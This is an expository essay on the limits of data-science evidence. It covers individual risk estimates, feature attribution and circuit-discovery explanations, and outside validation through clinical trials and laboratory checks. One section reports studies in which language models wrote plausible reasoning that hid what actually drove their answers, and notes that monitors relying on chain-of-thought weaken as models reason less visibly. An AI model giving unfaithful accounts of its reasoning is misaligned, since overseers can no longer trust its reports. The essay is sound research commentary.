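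Both models still give older patients on blood thinners an 18% risk of a bleed, although 33% of them have one. The method never examined this group because the models agreed about it. Roth and colleagues state that the procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that their predictions are true. A further calibration test would reveal this error, because only patients in this group still get 18%.

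The method is practical because the amount of data it needs does not depend on how complex the models are or how much information they use about each person. But halving the share of patients on whom the models may still disagree takes roughly eight times as much data, none of which can have been used to train either model. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity persists because developers usually choose among models of one type, and a corrected model may not belong to that type.

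They also consider an objection about a person they call Kasey. If two models agree on 99% of people and Kasey is in the other 1%, the high rate of agreement does not help him. They reply that few people can be in his position, so a panel of experts could examine their cases, or the decision-maker could use whichever estimate favours them. This is a good reply for an institution that has to plan its work, but it still leaves Kasey without a definite risk. It also misses anyone about whom both models make the same mistake, because the models agree and nobody will send that person to the experts.

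### Two readings of Brodie's claim

Brodie writes that no technique can estimate risks in specific cases. He could mean that every patient has a true risk that nobody can learn from data, or that there is no single number to learn.

Records of outcomes cannot show which probability is right for a single case. Roth and colleagues imagine one world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance was always 0 or 100%. Both worlds would produce the same kind of weather records.

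Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist and treats risk as relative to the information used. On many days, a forecaster who knows only whether it rained on earlier days might give a 40% chance of rain. A colleague who also knows the wind and temperature might give 20% on some of those days and 60% on others. Both forecasters can be calibrated, as models A and B were. The colleague's forecasts are more useful, but someone with still more information would give different ones.

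Dawid also proved that forecasters with the same information must come to agree in the long run if each is calibrated on every set of days they could select using that information. This is the strongest reason to regard such forecasts as more than personal opinion. But changing the forecasts for a finite number of days does not affect long-run calibration, so the result does not determine the risk for any particular day. Also, no method is certain to produce forecasts calibrated in this way.

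If true individual risks exist, knowledge from outside the data might help people estimate them more accurately, for example by showing which patients are alike in relevant ways. If they don't exist, the limit applies to every statistical forecast, including a doctor's. A radiologist who puts a patient's chance of a bleed at 5% is also drawing on earlier patients, and has decided, perhaps without noticing, which of them are similar to this one. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that calling the 5% a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor still has to decide which facts should determine that belief. So if there is no true individual risk, Brodie's claim gives no reason to trust a doctor's estimate more than a model's.

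According to Dawid, people can still estimate individual risks. They can test a forecaster's estimates on many cases and, if the estimates hold up, place limited confidence in the next one. They also have to choose how much detail about each case to use, because more detailed estimates are harder to test. The hospital might use only age and the sharpness of the scan, leaving out the blood thinners, and tell doctors that the miss rate it reports is for blurred scans of patients over 80. Dawid suggests that, in court cases, the law could specify which characteristics to use, and people could appeal if they think it leaves out an important fact about them.

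## Why a plausible explanation of a model can be false

If a doctor knew why the classifier had cleared a scan, she could better judge whether its record on other patients applies to this one. Suppose the software colours the parts of the image that lowered the score, and they all lie inside the brain, where fresh blood would show. She concludes that the score is low because the scan shows no blood. Her explanation is plausible because it would convince other informed people, but it is faithful only if the score depends on signs of blood. A classifier that responds to the grain of one scanner's images could produce the same coloured areas, because the grain covers the brain too.

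Brodie asks for a plausible explanation before anyone relies on a result. This requirement protects patients only if plausible explanations are usually faithful to how the model works, but common methods of explaining models often produce plausible explanations that are unfaithful.

### Feature attribution

The coloured picture is an example of feature attribution, which gives each input to a model, or *feature*, a number for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, relies on Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members.

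SHAP compares a patient with a baseline, such as the patients in the training data. Starting from a baseline patient, it replaces one feature at a time with the new patient's value and records how much the output changes. The size of each change can depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages over all orders. If the model has *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*f*(*S* and *j*) − *f*(*S*)]

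The sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *f*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the new patient's values and the others have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. If the baseline contains many patients, SHAP averages the results over them.

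Suppose a model uses only age and blood thinners, and predicts the actual bleeding rate for each of the four groups in the earlier table: 1% with neither risk factor, 3% with either one and 33% with both. Take a younger patient without blood thinners as the baseline and an older patient on blood thinners as the new case. If age changes first, it raises the risk by 2 points, from 1% to 3%. If age changes last, it raises the risk by 30 points, from 3% to 33%. The Shapley value of age is the average, 16 points. Blood thinners also get 16 points, and the two values add up to the full 32-point difference.

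If the same patient did not take blood thinners, the model's estimate would be 30 points lower, not 16 points lower as a doctor might conclude from the Shapley value. The Shapley value is correct, but it measures how much of the 32 points is credited to blood thinners when the total is divided between the two features.

### The impossibility theorem

Shapley values are *complete*, meaning they add up to the difference between the output for the patient and the average output for the baseline. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's Shapley value depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the patient, and generally has both properties too.

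Feature attribution methods explain a model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Developers often regard two properties of some of these methods as strengths: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people who use a method with both properties, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, to infer how a model responds to changes in its inputs may do no better than guessing.

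A model with one input shows why. If the baseline is 0, completeness alone fixes the attribution at *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). Compare these two models at *x* = 1:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*²

The models *f* and *g* both output 1 at *x* = 1 and 0 at *x* = 0, so the input has an attribution of 1 in both. But if the input rises to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 and *g* falls to 0.88. An attribution of zero also doesn't show how the output responds to a change in the input. The model *x*² − *x* has an attribution of zero at *x* = 1, yet its output rises as steeply there as *f* does.

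The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Let *a* be the probability that she answers correctly if it rises, and *b* the probability if it falls, each for the model on which she does worst. Then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution gives the user no guaranteed advantage.

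The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but have the same attribution. This works because completeness only ties the attribution to the average output for the baseline. Changing a model's output far from the patient changes that average, and so the attribution, without changing the model's behavior near the patient. If the user answers "rises" with probability *q* when she sees this attribution, she is right with probability *q* for one model and 1 − *q* for the other, and these add up to 1. The argument requires that part of the baseline lies away from the patient and that the type of model is flexible enough to include both constructed models, as neural networks usually are. The same proof works for other questions, such as whether the output depends on a feature at all.

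This is a worst-case result, and training on real data might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the patient's own values, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, which may be a harder test than treating a whole region as one feature.

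People have relied on such inferences in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials, in which the researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. Their conclusion may be right, but such a value is not good evidence for it.

Even the idea of an "important" feature is unclear. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that different attribution methods give very different results for the same prediction, so the methods cannot all be measuring the same thing. They compare attributions to statistics such as the mean, which are useful because people know which questions they can use them to answer.

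A model's accuracy does not make its explanations more trustworthy. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly retrained models on random samples from the same tables of data. The rankings of important features were less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

### Circuit discovery and identifiability

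Attribution methods such as SHAP treat a network as a black box, while *mechanistic interpretability* studies its internal parts. In circuit discovery, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a certain behaviour by itself. They disable other parts, check whether the output stays the same, and work out what the remaining neurons compute. The resulting explanation describes which part of the network produces the behaviour and what method it uses.

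Disabling a part is an experiment on the model, so it provides better evidence than a picture. But several explanations may fit the results equally well. This resembles underspecification, in which many models fit the same data, except that here many explanations fit a single finished model. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, gives an example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher disables just one neuron, the network still works, so the other appears to explain the behaviour. Choosing the smaller explanation does not help, because both are the same size. A better experiment is to set the input to 0 and force one neuron to 1. The output changes to 1 whichever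 neuron is forced, so a correct explanation has to include both.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for competing explanations of a network small enough to search completely. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether either input is 1 while the other is 0.

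The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible methods and searching for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the method and the corresponding neurons in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

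These totals overstate the variety, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same method. More seriously, two different methods both passed the strictest test available.

The median number of explanations that the circuit-first approach found rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects this should have to demonstrate it.

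They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable if the hospital only wants to predict the classifier's output on scans like those the researchers studied. But two explanations that agree on those scans may lead to different predictions for scans from a new scanner, where the hospital most needs an explanation.

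### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without allowing for some to succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Coloured maps for image classifiers can still look convincing after researchers randomize the network. Other methods have found seemingly meaningful features, and even circuits, in random networks. These explanations are false because the networks have learned nothing.

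The paper proposes a test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomized copies, and count the number *k* of copies that score at least as well. The p-value, which measures how easily such a score could arise without any training, is then

(1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

With 100 copies, none of which match the trained network, this is 1/101, or about 1%.

The paper applied this test to *probes*, simple models trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. One set of probes was trained to predict from the activity of Google's language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Random layers scramble information about the words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn to use it.

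Other results passed this test. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on those of the randomized copies. In another language model, probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the final layers than on randomized layers. The test can therefore distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in its input.

Passing the test shows that training made a difference, but not that the network uses the information or that the explanation is the only one that fits. In the example with neurons A and B, an explanation that mentions only A could easily pass. However, the test takes little effort, and an explanation that fails it gives no reason to believe that the network has learned what the explanation describes.

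### Thousands of analyses of one model

People who analyse the same model also have to choose among many reasonable settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for circuit discovery. Part of the motive was that European law requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work.

The study used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and a simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and planned 18,480 combinations before the main run. They differed in the discovery method, the way of disabling parts of the network, the measure of success and several other choices.

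One of the seven discovery methods would not run, which left 15,840 planned analyses. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the required standard, so 7,561 were usable. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how much of the network takes part. If *N* is the number of usable analyses and *n* is the number that led to a given statement, the probability that two analyses chosen at random disagree is

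1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where the sum covers all the statements. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The next, from 28%, placed it in the late layers and in few components. A network's layers work one after another, so these are contradictory accounts of where the main work happens.

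Agreeing on a single setting would not have solved the problem. The measure of success mattered most, but when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed when the statements mentioned only the layers.

The evidence suggests that the analyses found different mechanisms, rather than describing the same one differently. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Circuits also tended to get different examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each was right.

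Circuit discovery did find something real. For circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits. The advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. Random circuits of 1,000 connections or more touch every component and always produce the same statement, so their stability means little. They made random circuits look more stable overall until Mahale took size into account.

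The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether larger models would give more or less stable results. The standard for discarding circuits affected some settings much more than others, so one of the four measures of success supplied 52% of the usable analyses instead of the planned 25%. The study also counts each combination equally, whereas real analysts might mostly choose the same few and so disagree less often. The 73.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often two experts would disagree about a modern system, but it shows that one competent analysis, reported alone, can give a false impression of certainty. Mahale suggests that developers report what share of the reasonable analyses supports their explanation.

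### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces these steps in the same way as any other output, and nothing guarantees that they accurately describe how it reached its answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several experiments that found unfaithful reasoning. In one, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions, asking models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes both times and wrote a reasonable-looking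 argument for each answer. More advanced models did this less often.

However, a chain of thought can also be part of the computation, because the model receives its own earlier text as input. If a model can solve a problem only by writing down intermediate results, the text must contain some of the computation. People who monitor models for bad behaviour rely on this.

The defence becomes weaker as models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found problems harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings give readers less reason to assume that the important steps are in the text, though neither shows that any particular piece of written reasoning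 is false.

Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its focus. The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Some of these tools translate the activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Two of the leading research groups now prioritise narrower questions than how a whole model works.

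### Asking the model directly

People can often answer a precise question about a model's behaviour by running the model. Suppose one clinic prints a small mark in the corner of its scans, and the hospital wants to know whether the mark affects the classifier. An engineer can erase the mark from 3,000 scans and run the classifier on both versions. If the label never changes, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of such scans for which erasing the mark would change the label. This bound does not depend on any theory of how the network works. The engineer has to erase the mark cleanly, because a black rectangle in its place could also affect the score.

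Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculated how many runs of the model it can take. Suppose we want to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with a probability of over 90%, which takes just over half an hour at a tenth of a second per run. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, because without one a narrow spike could lie between the tested values. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features, so searching every combination of pixels in a scan this way is infeasible.

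A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 2,000 euros higher. Bordt and colleagues consider this one of the few kinds of explanation with a clear meaning, and it requires no special knowledge to understand. But it applies to only one case, and another applicant might need a different change.

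### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining inscrutable ones. A good argument for this is that a simple explanation could replace a complicated model if it matched the model on every input. Otherwise, the explanation is false for some inputs, and users may not know which.

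In a readable model, such as a small decision tree, the explanation is the model itself, so it is necessarily faithful. Bordt and colleagues discuss additive models, which have one curve for each feature and add up the results. A doctor can tell from the curves how the output would change if a patient were ten years older, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, because that also depends on how the features are distributed among the patients.

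A faithful explanation of a model can also mislead people about the world. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The data did contain this pattern, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. A readable model makes it easier to notice such a pattern, but recognizing it as a danger takes medical knowledge.

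Readable models can also be unstable. Gan and colleagues included decision trees and other readable models in their tests. If a new sample of patients leads to a different tree, each tree still explains its own output correctly, but neither is strong evidence about which features matter in the disease.

Rudin disputes the common view that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is easier to accept for a table of ages, blood pressures and test results than for images. A pixel has no medical meaning by itself, and nobody knows how to write a short rule about pixels that finds brain bleeds. So the hospital will probably have to rely on tests that answer specific questions about its classifier.

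### Explanations that can carry weight

An explanation deserves weight if it answers a defined question and has passed a test that a false explanation would probably have failed. Researchers can test whether the clinic's mark affects the score by erasing the mark, and whether one part of a network contributes to the output by changing that part. Claims about how the whole network works need more support, including comparisons with randomized copies of the network and agreement among different reasonable analyses. Even then, another explanation may fit equally well.

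Coloured maps and written reasoning are still useful as leads, but they are better at pointing to a possible problem than at ruling one out. If the map highlights the clinic's mark, the engineer has a good reason to test the program with the mark erased. If the map highlights only the brain, the hospital has learned very little, because a program that relies on the mark or on the scanner's grain might produce a similar map. Direct tests are also limited, because they cover only the cues that somebody thought to test.

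This makes Brodie's condition, as stated, too weak. If a method can produce a plausible explanation of an untrained network, its plausible explanation of a trained one is little evidence that the trained network carried out the intended analysis. The hospital should instead require an explanation that has passed tests on questions that matter for its patients, such as whether the score depends on the scanner, the clinic or the patient's movement.

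## Evidence from outside data science

Even someone who knows exactly how a model works can be wrong about what its output means. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk is an example.

### Asthma and intensive care

The pattern first appeared in the mid-1990s, in a large research project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma rule came from a less accurate program whose output people could read.

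*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk about the project, reports that the researchers asked doctors about the pattern, and the doctors thought it was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma also probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

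A hypothetical example shows why the researchers had to ask. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,100 patients with pneumonia and sent every patient with asthma, and nobody else, to intensive care.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

No analysis of this table can separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care, because the two always occur together. Let *a* be the change in the death rate due to asthma and *c* the change due to intensive care, both in percentage points, and suppose for simplicity that the effects add up. Then

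11 + *a* + *c* = 5

so *a* + *c* = −6. This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values solve it.

| Effect of asthma (*a*) | Effect of intensive care (*c*) | Death rate of asthma patients given ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 5% |
| 0 | −6 | 11% |
| +14 | −20 | 25% |

All three rows fit the hospital's records perfectly. If the hospital gave its next 100 asthma patients ordinary care, about 5, 11 or 25 would die, depending on which row is true. Records of a million more patients treated the same way would only measure the −6 more precisely.

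An ordinary test of the model would not reveal the problem either. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is well calibrated and stays so as long as doctors keep sending these patients to intensive care. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, it changes the treatment that made the prediction true.

The doctors' knowledge rules out the first row, in which asthma protects people. It does not show whether asthma adds 5 points to the death rate or 14, or how much of the lower death rate came from intensive care rather than from seeking help early. But knowing the direction of the effect was enough to decide that asthma was no reason to send a patient home.

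The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they decided against using them because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received especially good care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead, in which people could see and change the weight given to asthma.

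Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the project's records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had recognized in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, but wanted someone to investigate before they changed the model.

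### Assumptions behind causal conclusions

A causal effect is *identified* if the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. We can attribute the 6-point reduction in the death rate in the invented table to intensive care if we assume that asthma itself has no effect, or just as validly to asthma if we assume that intensive care has no effect. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the phrase "no causes in, no causes out" for the general principle that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

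Real records are rarely as extreme as this table. Suppose 20 more asthma patients received ordinary care and two of them died, a rate of 10%. Intensive care now appears to lower the death rate of asthma patients by 5 percentage points. But if doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, these 20 patients were less likely to die than the others under either kind of care, and the true benefit is larger. An analyst can compare patients of similar age and oxygen level, but must then assume that nothing else influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. The analyst cannot confirm this from the records, because the assumption is partly about things nobody recorded.

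In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the researchers know from the trial's design that how ill patients are does not influence their treatment. The groups differ only by luck in everything except the treatment, and statisticians can calculate how much difference luck is likely to make. But nobody would deny intensive care to asthma patients at random, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise care just to get better data for a model.

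Whether the hospital should use the head-scan classifier is also a causal question, even though the classifier only has to recognize a bleed that is already there. The hospital wants to know whether patients will do better if doctors first read the scans that the program has not cleared, and old labeled scans contain no information about that.

### Protein structures in the laboratory

Laboratory measurement is the most direct outside evidence because it can show whether an individual prediction is right. Brodie's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. Brodie holds that nobody can fully explain or prove AlphaFold's results within data science, and that scientists validate them by other means, such as cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of frozen molecules.

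*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predicted structures for 102 proteins with measurements from X-ray crystallography. In this method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and use the scattered rays to map its electrons, and therefore its atoms. Some predictions matched the maps very closely, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures experimenters had determined for the same proteins.

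AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far the predicted positions were from those in the experimental structures, in ångströms (Å). Neighbouring atoms in a protein are usually 1 to 2 Å apart.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
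| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The scores are clearly informative, so a model's output can help people estimate the risk of error in part of a single prediction. But researchers needed experiments to learn how accurate the parts that score 90 are. The experiments have errors too. When researchers crystallize the same protein in two different ways, the positions of its atoms typically differ by 0.3 Å.

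The check also relied partly on the predictions it was testing. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but lose part of the information needed to calculate the map, so researchers often fill the gap with a first guess at the structure. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold's predictions as that first guess and improved them in repeated rounds. This could bias the maps toward the predictions, so the remaining disagreements are strong evidence of error. About 7% of the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain, were clearly incompatible with the maps. The figure was the same for the amino acids that the original publications had discussed by name, which often matter for the protein's function.

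A protein's shape depends on temperature, the surrounding solution and the molecules attached to it. These conditions differ between a crystal and a living cell, so a prediction that matches the crystal may still be wrong for the protein in the body. The accuracy needed also depends on the purpose. *Quantification of the Impact of Structure Quality* reports that calculations of how strongly a drug binds to a protein were less accurate with structures from AlphaFold 2 and 3 than with crystal structures. By contrast, in *Mutational binding assessment for TCR engineering on experimental and AlphaFold 3 scaffolds*, a study of 30 immune receptors attached to their targets, the predicted frameworks of the receptors were on average within 0.78 Å of the measured ones. That is less than the 0.86 Å difference between measured frameworks of attached and unattached receptors.

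Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and doing experiments to confirm the details. This works well in a laboratory, where a wrong hypothesis wastes some time and money, but a doctor with a patient in the scanner cannot always wait for confirmation.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial, which tested an AI system in use in Swedish breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists there read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk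 ones.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Counting them takes time, but it reveals cancers that every reader overlooked.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
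| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed to show that AI support is not much worse than standard reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported method narrowly passed because the upper end of that interval was below the 20% limit.

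A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, so the result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports that AI support "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%.

The evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI is stronger. They found 81% of the cancers diagnosed in the AI group and 74% in the other group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would be unnecessary.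 Two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers are of each kind, or whether fewer women die.

The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It tested the software together with the radiologists, so it offers no evidence that the software could work alone. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening, due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

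The MASAI trial did not require anyone to explain how the software works, and its comparison would be just as valid if nobody could. This is the trial's most important feature for Brodie's argument, because it means that a trial can support the use of a result without the plausible explanation Brodie demands, although people still have to interpret what the trial measured.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

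Trials can also test whether models that score highly on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have the effects that people hope for or fear. Leading language models outperform experts on some benchmarks on planning and troubleshooting biological experiments. This has raised concern that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the models' usual safeguards.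 The participants received no instructions for the experiments, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models produced no measurable gain on this main outcome. The group with the models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

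The participants' records suggest why benchmark scores were a poor guide. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Forty percent of the participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work to one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video of someone handling cells shows things that text does not.

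The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. After seeing the data, they also decided to analyze all the tasks together, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

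The trial also leaves out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps. But an attacker might have more training, more time or better tools than these students. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much models could help novices in mid-2025, but the models have changed since then, so it is weak evidence about what someone can do with those of late 2026.

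### Where data science ends

Researchers use statistics to design randomised trials and analyse the results. If statistics belongs to data science, it seems wrong to count a trial as evidence from outside the field.

Many statisticians define data science broadly. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), John Tukey counted planning how to gather data and interpreting the results as parts of data analysis. David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) builds on Tukey and describes a "greater data science" that covers both gathering and modelling data. *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (2019), by Miguel Hernán and two colleagues, divides data science into description, prediction and causal inference.

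Under these definitions, MASAI and the count of Waymo's crashes are both data science. Brodie's claim that no technique in the field can estimate a risk would then be false, at least for risks to groups. He also counts statistics among the conventional methods of data science, so he can't easily place a trial's calculations outside the field.

Brodie writes in his 2024 paper that scientists make discoveries by experimenting on the phenomenon itself, whereas data scientists make them by analysing data that represent it. By this distinction, assigning women to two kinds of screening and waiting to see who develops cancer is an experiment, while calculating from the results that the rate was 12% lower is data analysis. No computation on existing mammograms could replace the experiment.

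Brodie and Hernán define data science differently, but they agree that a hospital needs expert knowledge as well as data. Hernán and his colleagues argue that causal inference requires expert knowledge of how the causes are connected, which an algorithm cannot extract from the data alone. The doctors supplied this kind of knowledge about asthma. Hernán treats it as part of a data scientist's work, while Brodie treats it as something the data scientist has to get from elsewhere.

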